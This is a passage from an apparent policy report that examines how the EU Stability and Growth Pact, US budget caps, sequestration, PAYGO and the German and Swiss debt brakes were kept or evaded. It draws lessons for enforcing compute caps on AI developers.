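Governments under the procedure may still have adjusted their budgets. Compliance with the deficit limit usually rises and falls with the economy, but it improved from 2011 to 2013 while the economy was getting worse. Most EU countries were then under the procedure or in a rescue programme. Compliance with the structural balance rule, which corrects for the economic cycle, rose from 34% in 2008–2011 to 56% in 2012–2019. A country complied with this rule if it had reached its objective or was improving its structural balance by at least 0.5% of GDP a year. Among countries that still failed, the average shortfall also shrank considerably between 2013 and 2016.

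It's hard to say how much of this the procedure caused. Investors were demanding high interest rates from several governments, and rescue loans came with their own conditions. A government that could no longer borrow cheaply would have had to cut its deficit even without the Pact. The procedure may have mattered more in countries that investors still trusted, by giving finance ministers a timetable and an argument against colleagues who wanted to spend more.

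Only euro countries can be fined for excessive deficits, yet Larch and Santacroce find that they complied slightly less often than other EU countries. Most of the EU countries with very high debts use the euro, so this doesn't show that the threat of fines reduced compliance. But if the threat had greatly increased compliance, the comparison would probably show it.

The Council opened excessive deficit procedures against Belgium, France and Italy in July 2024. Between 2024 and 2025, Belgium's deficit rose from 4.4% to 5.2% of GDP, while France's fell from 5.8% to 5.1% and Italy's from 3.4% to 3.1%. Italy's largest drop, from 7.1% in 2023 to 3.4% in 2024, came mostly before the procedure could have had much effect. These figures are not corrected for the economic cycle, and one year is too short to judge a procedure that gives governments several years to adjust.

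### The defence clause

The Pact has escape clauses for exceptional events, and a general one relaxed the rules for every country from 2020 to 2023 because of the pandemic and its aftermath. The old rules formally applied again in 2024. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase* reports that the European Fiscal Board thinks the Commission paid less attention to enforcing them while it prepared for the new ones.

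In 2025 the Commission invited governments to use a national escape clause for defence. A government that uses it may exceed its spending path by up to 1.5% of GDP for four years if the excess comes from higher military spending. The extra spending still adds to the deficit and the debt, but the Commission doesn't treat it as a breach. The clause covered 16 countries by November 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission outlines priorities to boost EU competitiveness*, and 19 a year later. For most of these countries, the rules last applied without an escape clause or a transition in 2019.

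For example, the Brussels Times reports that the Commission expects Belgium's net spending to grow by 3.1% in 2027. This is above Belgium's limit, but the country still counts as compliant because the clause gives it a margin of 0.7% of GDP for military spending. The Commission expects that, without new policies, Belgium's deficit will be 5.7% of GDP in 2028, level with France's as the highest in the euro area.

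The European Fiscal Board supported the clause in 2025 because Russia's war against Ukraine had created a clear emergency. Even then, Hasekamp warned that it must not become "a back door for broader fiscal loosening" (Agence Europe, *European Fiscal Board recommends fiscal restraint for euro area*). A year later, the Commission extended the clause to some energy measures. Governments had to keep these within the existing 1.5% allowance and under separate caps (European Commission, *2026 Spring Semester Package presents a roadmap for advancing economic resilience*, 2026). But countries that had already used their full allowance, such as Estonia and Latvia, could exceed it within set limits. Hasekamp found the justification less obvious this time and called the extension a bad signal (Agence Europe, *European Fiscal Board criticises fiscal flexibility that would be granted to EU countries*).

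The exception has therefore become slightly broader, although the extension is capped and spending on energy security has some connection to the original emergency. A compute treaty with exceptions for medicine or safety research would face similar pressure, because asking for an existing exception to cover one more worthy purpose is much easier than asking for a new one.

### When is it right to miss a limit?

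Some critics think governments were right to break the Pact. Romano Prodi called it "stupid" in 2002 because it was too rigid, even though he was then president of the Commission, which had to enforce it. If a recession pushes a deficit from 2% to 4%, a government has to raise taxes or cut spending to get back below 3% while people are losing their jobs. That can deepen the recession and reduce tax revenue further, so the government may have to make even more cuts to reach 3%.

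On this view, Germany and France weren't necessarily wrong to exceed 3% in 2003, and the 2005 reform was an admission that the original rule had paid too little attention to the economic cycle. The old debt test could be even harsher. To reduce its debt ratio by 3.7 points a year during a recession, Italy would have had to run very large surpluses, and the cuts might have shrunk GDP enough to raise the ratio. The newer spending rules are meant to avoid these problems, but they create others. For example, it is hard to see what the euro area would gain if Ireland or Cyprus cut spending to return to its spending path while running a surplus.

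The argument is convincing for recessions but doesn't explain why so many governments also missed the structural and expenditure rules in good years, when those rules require restraint to leave room for borrowing in a slump. Before 2008, and again before the pandemic, many governments met the easier deficit and debt rules but neglected the others, and the Commission and the Council had enough discretion to overlook this. Early signs of the same habit have appeared under the new framework. The European Fiscal Board (2026) reports that some governments seem to be raising their spending paths when growth is higher than expected.

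The tracker's data also suggest that the limits weren't usually the cause of badly timed budgets. Countries that complied more often with the deficit and spending rules were less likely to tighten their budgets in bad times and loosen them in good ones. This is probably partly because a government with low debt can borrow in a recession, whereas one that has spent its boom revenues may have to make cuts.

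## Did automatic spending cuts make United States budget limits hold?

The EU has never fined a government for an excessive deficit, partly because politicians would have to vote for the fine. Since 1985 the United States has tried to avoid the need for such a vote by passing laws that cut spending automatically if Congress breaks a budget limit. These limits held well from 1991 to 1997 and held partly after 2011. At other times Congress usually raised the limit or cancelled the cuts, which it can do by passing another law.

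### The deficit targets of 1985

In fiscal year 1985 (October 1984 to September 1985), the federal deficit was $212 billion, or 5.1% of GDP. In December 1985 President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a maximum deficit for each year and required a balanced budget by 1991. If the forecast deficit was too high, the president had to order an automatic spending cut, called a sequestration. Half of the cut came from defence and half from other programmes, with a uniform percentage cut within each group.

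Phil Gramm, one of the three senators, told the Senate Finance Committee in 2011 that the threat of cuts was meant to "force compromise and action", and that making the cuts was never the aim. The table compares the deficit targets with the deficits, in billions of dollars. The targets come from the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) and the deficits from its earlier *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act*.

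| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | | 221.2 |
| 1987 | 144 | | about 149 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155.1 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | about 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 220.4 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | target replaced |
| 1992 | | 28 | target replaced |
| 1993 | | 0 | target replaced |

The government missed the target every year, even after Congress relaxed the targets in 1987 and postponed a balanced budget to 1993. Robert Reischauer (1991), then director of the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO), concluded that "when targets become too tough to meet, the targets get raised".

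### How the government avoided the cuts

Nobody knows a year's deficit until the year is over, when it is too late to cut that year's spending. The act therefore relied on a forecast made in August, before the fiscal year began. Officials updated the forecast in October for new laws but kept its economic assumptions. If the deficit turned out higher than forecast, the act required no further cuts.

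This gave both Congress and the president a reason to want a low forecast. At first the act used the average of forecasts by CBO and the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and the head of Congress's audit office decided whether cuts were necessary. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress could remove could not have this power. The 1987 revision gave that decision to OMB, so the president's staff made the forecast that could force him to cut spending.

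In October 1989 OMB forecast a deficit of $116 billion for fiscal 1990. Congress then passed further savings meant to bring it below $110 billion, the level that triggered automatic cuts. The actual deficit was twice that level. Reischauer blamed optimistic assumptions and creative accounting, but bad luck mattered too. Even CBO, which had less reason to be optimistic, forecast only $138 billion in early 1990. In another analysis that year, CBO estimated the deficit at $37 billion more than the administration did. Deposit insurance, which repays savers when banks fail, accounted for $31 billion of the difference.

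The government could also lower one year's deficit by delaying payments, since a bill paid on 1 October instead of 30 September counts towards the next year's deficit. Selling an asset reduces the deficit only in the year of the sale. Senator Pete Domenici, who supported the act, admitted to the Los Angeles Times (1989) that struggling to meet one year's target sometimes made things worse later.

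Exemptions further weakened the threat of automatic cuts. Social Security, Medicaid, food stamps and veterans' pensions were exempt, and Medicare could lose no more than 2% a year, so other programmes had to bear larger cuts. Reischauer (1992) pointed out that supporters of an exempt programme had a reason to block a budget agreement, because an agreement might reduce its funding, while the automatic cuts could not.

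By October 1990 OMB was forecasting a deficit of $147 billion for fiscal 1991, against a target of $64 billion. The act would have required cuts of 34.7% in defence and 31.6% in other non-exempt programmes. Congress postponed the cuts, then cancelled them as part of an agreement to reduce deficits by about $500 billion over five years.

In 1991 Reischauer said this threat had helped keep negotiations going, but eight months later he said the required cuts had become so large that the threat "ceased to be credible" and no longer spurred action. Both accounts may be partly right. Few people can have expected Congress to let a third of defence spending be cut, but Congress still had to pass a law to prevent the cut, and that gave both sides a reason to negotiate.

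### Limiting what Congress controls

The 1990 agreement included the Budget Enforcement Act, which largely replaced fixed deficit targets with limits on Congress's decisions. The act put annual caps on discretionary spending, the money that Congress approves each year for the military and government agencies. It also introduced a pay-as-you-go rule, known as PAYGO, for taxes and mandatory spending, which goes to anyone who qualifies under existing law. Under PAYGO, new tax and mandatory spending laws could not, taken together, increase the deficit. A $10 billion tax cut therefore had to be offset by $10 billion of tax increases or cuts in mandatory programmes.

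OMB recorded the costs and savings of new laws on a "scorecard". If the scorecard showed a net cost at the end of a session, this would trigger cuts in mandatory programmes. A breach of a spending cap would trigger cuts only in the category that exceeded it. If a recession reduced tax revenue, the deficit could rise without any breach.

Congress kept to these limits quite well until 1997. Douglas Holtz-Eakin told a House committee in *Reforming the Federal Budget Process* (2004) that discretionary appropriations fell by an average of 1.1% a year from 1991 to 1997, even before adjusting for inflation. New tax and mandatory spending laws did not add to the deficit overall. The only automatic cuts were two small, accidental ones for fiscal 1991. Congress cancelled the first, which came from a drafting error. The second cut $13 from every million dollars in domestic accounts and saved $1.4 million.

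The deficit fell steadily after 1992 and became a surplus in 1998. Holtz-Eakin gives the act some of the credit, but the end of the Cold War had made it easier to cut defence spending, and a strong economy was bringing in more tax.

Once the budget was in surplus, Congress lost interest in the limits but did not repeal them. The caps did not cover spending that Congress and the president both called an emergency, and the act did not define an emergency or limit the amount of emergency spending. Emergency appropriations totalled $52 billion from 1991 to 1997, not counting the Gulf War, and $78 billion in 1999 and 2000 alone. They stayed high in 2001 and 2002, mainly because of the September 11 attacks, which were a real emergency. But Congress also raised the caps on new spending authority for ordinary purposes by $99 billion for 2001 and $134 billion for 2002.

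Congress treated PAYGO the same way, erasing more than $700 billion of costs from the scorecard for 2001 to 2006. Most of this came from President Bush's 2001 tax cut. Congress complied legally by changing the law each time, but the original limits no longer restrained it.

### The PAYGO scorecard since 2010

The caps and PAYGO expired in 2002. Congress brought PAYGO back in 2010 with two scorecards, which record the average annual cost of new laws over five and ten years. If, when a session of Congress ends, either scorecard shows a cost for the coming year, the president must order cuts in mandatory spending.

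No president has ever had to order automatic cuts under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) found that between 2010 and 2025 Congress kept or wiped about $17.1 trillion off the ten-year scorecard. The five-year figure is $12.1 trillion, but the two mostly measure the same laws, so they shouldn't be added together. Only about $2 trillion of the ten-year total came from emergency designations, nearly three-quarters of it in 2020, during the pandemic. Congress kept another $7.8 trillion off by writing into new laws that some or all of their costs didn't count.

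Five laws changed balances already on the scorecards, and the largest erasures were recent. Lynch (2026) reports that Congress postponed the balances in 2022, then set them to zero in December 2024 and again in November 2025. The November 2025 law mainly erased the cost of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of July 2025. OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) put the costs from that year's laws at $529 billion a year on the five-year scorecard and $444 billion on the ten-year one, before Congress set both to zero. OMB's *Statutory Estimates of Pay-As-You-Go Legislation* (2026) confirmed in June that the new session had started with zero balances.

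According to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*, the automatic cuts would have been at most $200 billion, because so much mandatory spending is exempt or protected. Congress found these cuts too harsh and cancelled them, but they would have been too small to enforce the rule anyway, since they covered less than 40% of the cost on the five-year scorecard.

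Even the size of the breach depended on how it was measured. Lynch reports official estimates that the July 2025 law would increase deficits by $3.4 trillion over ten years or reduce them by $366 billion, depending on the baseline. Much of the dispute is over whether extending tax cuts that were due to expire counts as a new cost. OMB recorded the cost as the PAYGO law required, but added in its report that the administration thought the July 2025 law saved $1.4 trillion.

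### The spending caps of 2011

The Budget Control Act of 2011 brought back caps on discretionary spending for ten years and told a committee of Congress to find further savings. If the committee failed, the caps would be lowered and some mandatory programmes would face automatic cuts. The committee failed. The Congressional Research Service (2015) reports that the original caps and the automatic cuts together should have reduced deficits by about $2 trillion.

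The cuts were due in January 2013. Congress postponed them to March and cancelled the first two months' worth, but about $85 billion in cuts then took effect. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester* calls this the first significant sequestration since 1986.

Congress then raised the caps for every remaining year, two years at a time.

| Law | Fiscal years | Total increase in the caps |
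|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 | 2014 and 2015 | $63 billion |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015 | 2016 and 2017 | $80 billion |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018 | 2018 and 2019 | $296 billion |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2019 | 2020 and 2021 | $321 billion |

These increases are measured from the lower caps that followed the committee's failure. The first two laws left the caps below the levels in the original 2011 agreement, so up to 2017 Congress had cancelled only part of the penalty. The 2018 law went above the original levels. Each increase lasted only two years, which made the next one hard to avoid. Without a new law, the caps for 2020 would have dropped by $126 billion, or 10%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Increasing the BCA Spending Limits*.

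Some spending was again outside the caps. The Senate Budget Committee's *Budget Roundup* (2019) counted almost $1 trillion of extra spending since 2012 under exceptions for wars, emergencies, disasters and a few other purposes. War funding made up $723 billion of it.

### The debt limit

The United States also has a legal limit on how much the federal government may owe. Congress raised it by $5 trillion to $41.1 trillion in July 2025, in the same law that greatly increased the deficit. Congress has raised, extended or redefined the limit 78 times since 1960, under presidents of both parties, according to the Treasury Department. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation counts 91 increases since the start of 1959. The totals differ because the two organizations count different kinds of change. Congress has also suspended the limit eight times since 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's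 *Debt Limit Suspensions* (2025).

The debt limit comes too late to control borrowing. Congress sets spending and taxes in other laws, and the Treasury borrows to cover the difference. When the debt reaches the limit, the Treasury can conserve cash for a few months, but then it can't pay all the bills Congress has already run up. Enforcing the limit would mean defaulting on some of them, which the Treasury says would cause a financial crisis. Even a member of Congress who thinks the debt is far too high has good reason to vote for an increase, because a default would do much more harm than more borrowing.

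The best defence of the debt limit is that it forces Congress to discuss the budget. Congress passed the 1985 deficit targets, their 1987 revision, the 2010 PAYGO law and the 2011 caps together with increases in the debt limit. A 2023 law suspended the limit and restored spending caps through 2025. But the July 2025 increase came with no comparable restraint. Shai Akabas of the Bipartisan Policy Center said that "neither party really views the debt limit as an effective tool for fiscal restraint", according to Fox Business' *US debt tops $37 trillion*.

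### Did the limits reduce spending anyway?

A limit that Congress keeps raising may still keep spending lower than it would otherwise have been. Reischauer argued in 1991 that the deficit, though far too high, would have been even worse without the laws of 1985 and 1990. The budget for fiscal 1988 supports his argument. Congress cancelled automatic cuts that would have saved $20 billion over a full year, but only after agreeing on other measures that CBO expected to save about $34 billion.

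The 2011 caps probably had a similar effect in their early years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011* notes that the law that delayed the 2013 cuts and the law that first raised the caps both offset their cost with savings elsewhere. Testimony from the American Action Forum, a policy institute, presents the original act and its first two amendments as a model for later changes.

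Roughly $1.2 trillion of the $2 trillion in savings projected in 2011 could have survived, since the four laws raised the caps by $760 billion in total. The government would have paid for its wars with or without the caps, so also subtracting all spending outside the caps, which would leave very little, would understate the savings. Even $1.2 trillion may be too high, because it assumes that Congress would otherwise have spent as much as forecasters expected. The House majority that insisted on the caps in 2011 wanted lower spending and might have achieved some of it without them.

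The case is much weaker for PAYGO since 2010. Congress could escape the rule with one sentence in a new law, so it can't have been much of an obstacle to the laws that cost the most. Some members may have dropped expensive proposals because they expected trouble with the scorecard, but there would be little evidence of it.

### Do harsher penalties get cancelled more often?

The table compares the automatic cuts that presidents ordered under these laws. The figures for 1986 to 1991 come from Keith's *Budget Sequesters* (2004), except for the large 1991 cuts under the old deficit target. The 2013 percentages apply to discretionary spending.

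| Fiscal year | Size of the cut | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 4.9% of defence, 4.3% of other programmes | Took full effect |
| 1988 | 10.5% and 8.5% | Congress cancelled it after two months |
| 1990 | 4.3% and 5.3% | Congress reduced the savings by nearly three-quarters |
| 1991, deficit target | 34.7% and 31.6% | Congress cancelled both the cut and the target |
| 1991, international cap | 1.9% | Congress cancelled it |
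| 1991, domestic cap | 0.0013% | Took full effect |
| 2013 | 7.8% and 5.0% | Took effect after Congress had delayed and reduced it |

Congress canceled the largest cuts, and the smallest went ahead, perhaps because it was too small to be worth stopping. The 1986 cut was moderate because the act limited the first year's savings to $11.7 billion, although the forecast deficit was $48.6 billion over the target. That cut wasn't fully automatic either, because the courts struck down the procedure and Congress then had to vote for the cut.

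The 2013 cuts are the main exception. Many members of both parties disliked them, but Republicans wanted to replace them with other spending cuts, and Democrats wanted the replacement to include tax increases. Without an agreement, the automatic cuts went ahead. Politicians therefore have a reason to cancel a harsh penalty, but they must also agree on what to do instead. Agreement is easier on the debt limit, because almost everyone prefers raising it to a default.

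The same problem could arise with AI. If hospitals and banks depended on a data centre, a government would hesitate to cut off its power over a training run slightly above the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten describe cutting off power as a last resort. The temporary cut in a company's compute share described in the first section is a milder penalty, so a regulator might actually impose it.

### Is it enough to limit what Congress controls?

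The contrast between the laws of 1985 and 1990 suggests that a limit should apply to something that the people bound by it control. A recession or a wave of bank failures could push the deficit past its target through no fault of Congress, whereas Congress could always keep to a spending cap by spending less. The 2010 PAYGO law also covers only what Congress controls, yet Congress has ignored it whenever it wanted to pass a large enough bill.

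The early 1990s differed because Congress and the president had already agreed on how to reduce the deficit, and the rules protected their agreement. Holtz-Eakin says that lawmakers largely ignored the rules once that agreement was gone. Reischauer, quoted in testimony by Van de Water, similarly concluded that budget procedures are much better at enforcing agreements than at forcing people to reach them. The 2011 caps fit this view. Until 2017, Congress stayed within the levels it had originally agreed on but exceeded the lower levels meant as a punishment.

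A developer can keep to a training-compute cap by stopping a run before it reaches the limit. But Congress changed its own rules despite having this kind of control, and a company can change its own pledge even more easily. If the cap is a law, a company can't repeal it, though it can lobby the legislature that passed it.

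## Which design features go with budget limits that are kept?

Governments keep to budget limits more often when an independent body enforces them and when someone warns of a breach before the year ends. Putting a limit in the constitution or attaching automatic penalties seems to help less than one might expect. Most of the evidence is correlational, and there is good reason to distrust it.

### Do strict limits cause restraint?

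A country whose voters dislike debt will probably elect careful governments, which will probably adopt strict limits. The country then has low deficits, but it might have had them without the limits. Governments may also adopt limits partly to show creditors and voters that they are prudent, as *Signaling to creditors and voters* argues. According to *Sustaining Compliance with Fiscal Rules*, countries that keep their limits tend to pay lower interest rates and have better credit ratings. It is hard to tell whether compliance brings these benefits, because healthy public finances would make it easier both to keep the limits and to get better rates and ratings.

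One way to avoid this problem is to study governments whose limits changed for reasons unrelated to their own wishes, as happened in Italy. In 1999 the central government restricted the growth of every municipality's "fiscal gap", which is its spending other than debt service minus its revenue other than transfers. A municipality that missed the target faced a 5% cut in central transfers, a ban on hiring and a 30% cut in some staff payments. In 2001 the central government exempted municipalities with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants.

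Mayors of towns above the 5,000 threshold also earn more, and higher pay attracts more educated candidates, so simply comparing towns just above and just below it would be misleading. Because the pay difference had existed for decades, *Do Fiscal Rules Matter* (Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano, 2016) measured the difference between the two groups before 2001 and subtracted it from the difference afterwards. For example, if towns just below the threshold had deficits €5 per person higher than towns just above it before the exemption, and €25 higher afterwards, the effect of the exemption would be €20 per person.

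The real estimate, from 1,050 towns with between 3,500 and 7,000 inhabitants, was also about €20 per person, or 2% of a town's budget. The fiscal gap grew by about 30% over four years. Exempt towns mainly charged lower taxes, while their spending was statistically similar to other towns' spending. The size of the effect, but not its direction, depends on how close to the threshold a town must be to enter the comparison. Deficits rose only where the mayor could run for re-election, and rose more where more parties sat on the council.

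This is strong evidence that a limit can restrain a government. But the central government imposed this limit on towns, which could not repeal it, and it collected standardised accounts and could withhold money. The Italian pact is therefore more like a law that binds an AI company than a company's own pledge.

American states are closer to the usual case, because they write their own rules. Almost all of them require a balanced budget, but some require only a balanced plan, while others forbid carrying a deficit into the next year. In *State Responses to Fiscal Crises* (1994), the economist James Poterba studied how states responded to unexpected deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s. For every $100 of unexpected deficit, states with weak rules cut spending by about $17 and states with strict rules by about $44.

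Henning Bohn and Robert Inman compared 47 states between 1970 and 1991 in *Balanced Budget Rules and Public Deficits* (1996). They found that rules worked when they applied to the actual year-end balance, and did much less when they applied only to the budget plan. Constitutional rules worked better than ordinary laws, particularly in states where voters elected the supreme court. Voters' attitudes are less likely to explain the whole result because many of these rules date from the nineteenth century and weren't chosen by today's voters. But they could still explain it, since a state that dislikes borrowing is more likely to have kept its old rule.

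Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter (2018), in *Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy*, combined the results of 30 studies on whether limits restrain governments. The effect was not statistically significant by the usual standards after they accounted for the bias that arises when researchers ignore why governments adopt limits, and for signs that significant results are more likely to be published. Without these adjustments, the results indicated that limits do restrain governments. The effect may still exist, but the studies don't establish it firmly.

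Other reviews are more positive. *The Economic Consequences of Fiscal Rules* (2023) concludes that limits reduce deficits, public spending and borrowing costs. *Do Fiscal Rules Undermine Public Investments* (Blesse, Dorn and Lay, 2023) cites the meta-analysis by Heinemann and his colleagues as evidence that limits work, though this is a generous reading of it.

### What separates kept limits from broken ones

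The most useful comparison of design features is Reuter's *When and why do countries break their national fiscal rules* (2017). He studied 51 limits that 20 EU countries set for themselves, separately from the EU's common rules, and found that governments kept them in 51% of the years between 1995 and 2015. He also estimated how each feature changes the chance of compliance when the other features and the country's politics and economy stay the same.

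The middle column below gives his main estimates, in percentage points. The last column gives estimates that also account for lasting differences between countries, such as voters' attitudes to debt.

| Feature of the limit | Change in the chance of compliance | Same, after removing lasting differences between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to a stock, such as debt, instead of a yearly flow | +69 | +52 |
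| Covers 10 percentage points more of public finances | +6 | +9 |
| Enforcement body one step more independent | +47 | +27 |
| Real-time warning of a likely breach | +29 | +24 |
| Monitoring body one step more independent | +17 | +18 (not significant) |
| Legal basis one step higher | −26 | −23 |

The steps for enforcement and monitoring go from no particular body, to a government body such as the finance ministry, to an independent authority or the national parliament. The steps for the legal basis go from a political commitment, to a coalition agreement, to an ordinary law, to the constitution. Automatic correction, tougher sanctions, escape clauses and media attention had no significant effect.

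These numbers are less precise than they look. Reuter had 316 yearly observations, and an independent body enforced the limit in 13% of them. The large figure for enforcement therefore comes from very few countries.

Politics, as well as design, affects whether governments keep to budget limits. Reuter found that governments were about 10 percentage points less likely to comply in an election year, and that more fragmented governments complied less often. This fits the Italian results, where the prospect of re-election and a larger number of parties were associated with larger deficits once the limit no longer applied.

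### Limits that are hard to amend

A constitutional limit should be harder to escape than one in an ordinary law, because an ordinary majority can repeal the law, while changing a constitution usually takes a larger majority, a referendum or both. The results for American states support this. In Europe, Reuter's raw figures show little difference, with governments keeping 53% of constitutional limits, 51% of those in ordinary laws and 56% of those in coalition agreements. He finds that a higher legal basis goes with lower compliance only when he controls for the limits' other features, partly because limits with a higher legal basis also tend to have stronger monitoring.

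He suggests that parties are more willing to follow limits they agreed on themselves than limits they inherited. This is plausible, but his data don't support it very well, because a change in the governing parties since the limit was introduced made no significant difference to compliance. Another possibility is that coalition partners choose numbers they already expect to meet.

Germany is a better test of constitutional limits, because its courts have enforced one against the government. The "debt brake", adopted in 2009, limits the federal structural deficit to 0.35% of GDP. Parliament can suspend it in a natural disaster or an emergency beyond the government's control, if a majority of all members agree and adopt a repayment plan. It did so from 2020 to 2022.

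In 2021 parliament authorised more pandemic borrowing than the government needed. The government moved €60 billion of the unused authority into a climate fund to spend in later years, when the limit applied again. Opposition members of parliament challenged the transfer, and the Federal Constitutional Court annulled it on 15 November 2023. The court said the government had not adequately explained how the climate projects answered the emergency. It also ruled that emergency borrowing authority must be used in the year for which parliament declares the emergency, and that parliament had changed the 2021 budget too late, after the year had ended.

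The government froze new spending commitments, and parliament suspended the limit for 2023 as well, although the year was nearly over. A dispute over the 2025 budget contributed to the collapse of the governing coalition in November 2024.

In March 2025 Germany's parliament amended the constitution to exempt defence and some other security spending above 1% of GDP from the limit, along with a new €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate protection. If Germany spent 3.5% of GDP on defence, it could borrow 2.5% of GDP outside the limit, about seven times the 0.35% it can borrow within it. The Christian Democrats, who had brought the court case and campaigned to keep the debt brake, led the change. They had the outgoing parliament pass it because the parties in favour would not have had a two-thirds majority in the new one.

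The court could stop a government from evading the limit, but a large majority could still change it. The ruling may even have made the amendment more likely by closing off an easier way to spend the money. Still, the constitution made the change difficult and visible. The incoming government had to bargain with the Greens for their votes, whereas the US Congress could erase costs from the PAYGO scorecard with a sentence in an ordinary law.

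The German case also depended on who could sue. A quarter of the members of parliament can ask the court to review a law, so the opposition didn't need the government's permission. If only a regulator can enforce a compute cap, a regulator that wants to avoid a fight can leave the cap unenforced.

### Targets the government controls

The American laws of 1985 and 1990 suggested that a limit works better when it applies to something the government controls. Reuter's figures give this some support. Governments kept limits on spending, which they largely decide, in 45% of years, and limits on the budget balance, which also depends on tax revenue, in 35%.

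But they kept debt limits in 88% of years, even though debt results from decades of decisions and is very hard to change quickly. This is probably because many of them were well below their limits. A country whose debt is 30% of GDP can keep a 60% limit for years without trying. Nine of the 11 debt limits belonged to formerly communist countries, many of which had little debt. Among all the limits on stocks, the average distance between the measured figure and the limit was 6.7% of GDP, compared with 1.9% for limits on yearly flows.

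A government's ability to keep a limit also depends on how much of the budget the limit covers. Governments kept limits on all levels of government together in 60% of years, but limits on central government alone in only 37%. A broad limit gives them more places to find savings, but it may also restrain them less. Gregori (2014) found that separate caps on running costs and investment had more effect in Italian towns than one cap on the total. This was probably because a town with a single cap could move money between the two.

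In Reuter's data, an unexpected fall in GDP did not significantly reduce compliance with national budget limits, so bad luck seems to explain fewer breaches than one might expect. This is consistent with the large effect of recessions on compliance with the EU's 3% deficit limit, because many of the national limits applied to spending, debt or a balance corrected for the economic cycle.

### Independent watchdogs

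A finance ministry that forecasts its own deficit has an incentive to be optimistic, especially when the deficit is close to the limit. Reuter cites a 2013 study by Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger, who found that European governments made biased forecasts when they risked breaking the 3% limit. The bias was smaller in countries with independent forecasters and strong national rules. An independent fiscal institution, a public body that checks forecasts and compliance, can make the forecast itself or publicly question the ministry's.

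In the European Fiscal Board's data on compliance with the EU's common rules, countries that set up independent budget watchdogs before 2011 score about 20 percentage points higher than countries that did so later. Countries with stronger national rules are also more likely to meet the EU's deficit and debt limits. The researchers who compiled the data don't claim that either feature causes compliance. The EU added independent scrutiny to its rules in 2011, so countries with older watchdogs had mostly created them by choice, and they may have complied more because they cared more about deficits.

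Timing seems to matter as much as independence. A watchdog that warns of a breach during the year, rather than reporting it afterwards, gives the government time to cut spending. Reuter found that when the budget balance before interest was worse than forecast, 61% of the governments that still kept their limit had a real-time warning system, compared with 32% of those that broke it. AI training could use similar warnings because a run's operations accumulate at a fairly predictable rate. A developer or inspector could see days or weeks in advance that a run was going to exceed a cap.

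This evidence has some weaknesses. Reuter's scale counts a national parliament as independent, although the governing parties usually control it. The warnings made a difference only outside the euro area, and independent monitoring only after the financial crisis.

Watchdogs can also be ignored or removed. The Congressional Budget Office has published respected forecasts since the 1970s, but Congress still cancelled its own limits when they became inconvenient. Belgium has one of Europe's older watchdogs, yet it had the third-largest deficit in the EU in 2025. Hungary created a fiscal council in 2009, but the government took away its funding and staff after it criticised the budget in 2010. A watchdog therefore needs a budget and a legal position that the government can't easily change. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit lack this protection, because the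 companies can withdraw their access.

### Automatic correction and the Swiss debt brake

In Reuter's raw figures, governments kept 61% of limits with automatic corrections or sanctions and 43% of limits with no planned response to a breach. The difference disappears once he allows for other features, perhaps because the same limits often had independent enforcement. He also suspects that governments don't apply the corrections consistently, which fits the American experience with automatic cuts. Italy's central government seems to have enforced its penalties at least partly, since Grembi and colleagues found that towns that appeared to miss their targets received lower transfers.

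Switzerland's federal debt brake is the most successful example of automatic correction. About 85% of voters approved it in 2001, and it has applied since the 2003 budget. It sets a ceiling on each year's federal spending:

$$\text{spending ceiling} = \text{expected revenue} \times \frac{\text{trend GDP}}{\text{actual GDP}}$$

Trend GDP is an estimate of what the economy would produce without booms or recessions. Suppose the government expects revenue of 100 billion francs. If GDP is 98% of trend, the ratio of trend GDP to actual GDP is about 1.02, so the government can spend 102 billion and run a deficit of 2 billion. If GDP is 102% of trend, the ratio is about 0.98 and the government must run a surplus of 2 billion. Over a whole economic cycle, deficits and surpluses should roughly cancel out, so the debt should stop growing.

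Revenue forecasts are usually wrong, and the Swiss correct for this with a "compensation account". At the end of the year, officials recalculate the ceiling with the actual figures. If revenue in the recession example turned out to be only 97 billion, the ceiling should have been about 99 billion. A government that had spent 102 billion would owe the account 3 billion and would have to make it up over several years through lower ceilings. If the account's total shortfall exceeds 6% of the previous year's spending, the government must eliminate the excess within three years.

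Under the Swiss rule, an optimistic forecast gains the government very little, because it has to make up the difference later. The American deficit targets of 1985 had no account to track such differences, so an administration that forecast a low deficit could avoid cuts altogether. The Swiss correction is small and gradual, which gives parliament less reason to cancel it.

Federal debt fell from about 130 billion francs in 2005 to about 97 billion in 2019, which took it from roughly a quarter of GDP to less than 14%. The formula aims only to keep debt stable. Revenue often exceeded forecasts, and departments often spent less than their budgets allowed.

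The debt brake may not be the only reason Switzerland's debt fell. A country in which 85% of voters support such a limit might have reduced its debt without one. Salvi and colleagues (2020) tried to account for this by comparing Switzerland with a weighted combination of similar countries, and concluded that the rule did lower debt. The rule was also less strict at first than the later record suggests. Parliament temporarily raised the ceilings until 2007 because the existing deficit was too large to eliminate immediately.

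No Swiss court can annul a federal budget for breaking the limit. The government and parliament keep to it mostly because they accept it and because any shortfall must be made up in the next budgets. An AI law could use a similar account for the temporary cuts in a company's compute share described in the first section.

### Escape clauses with a return date

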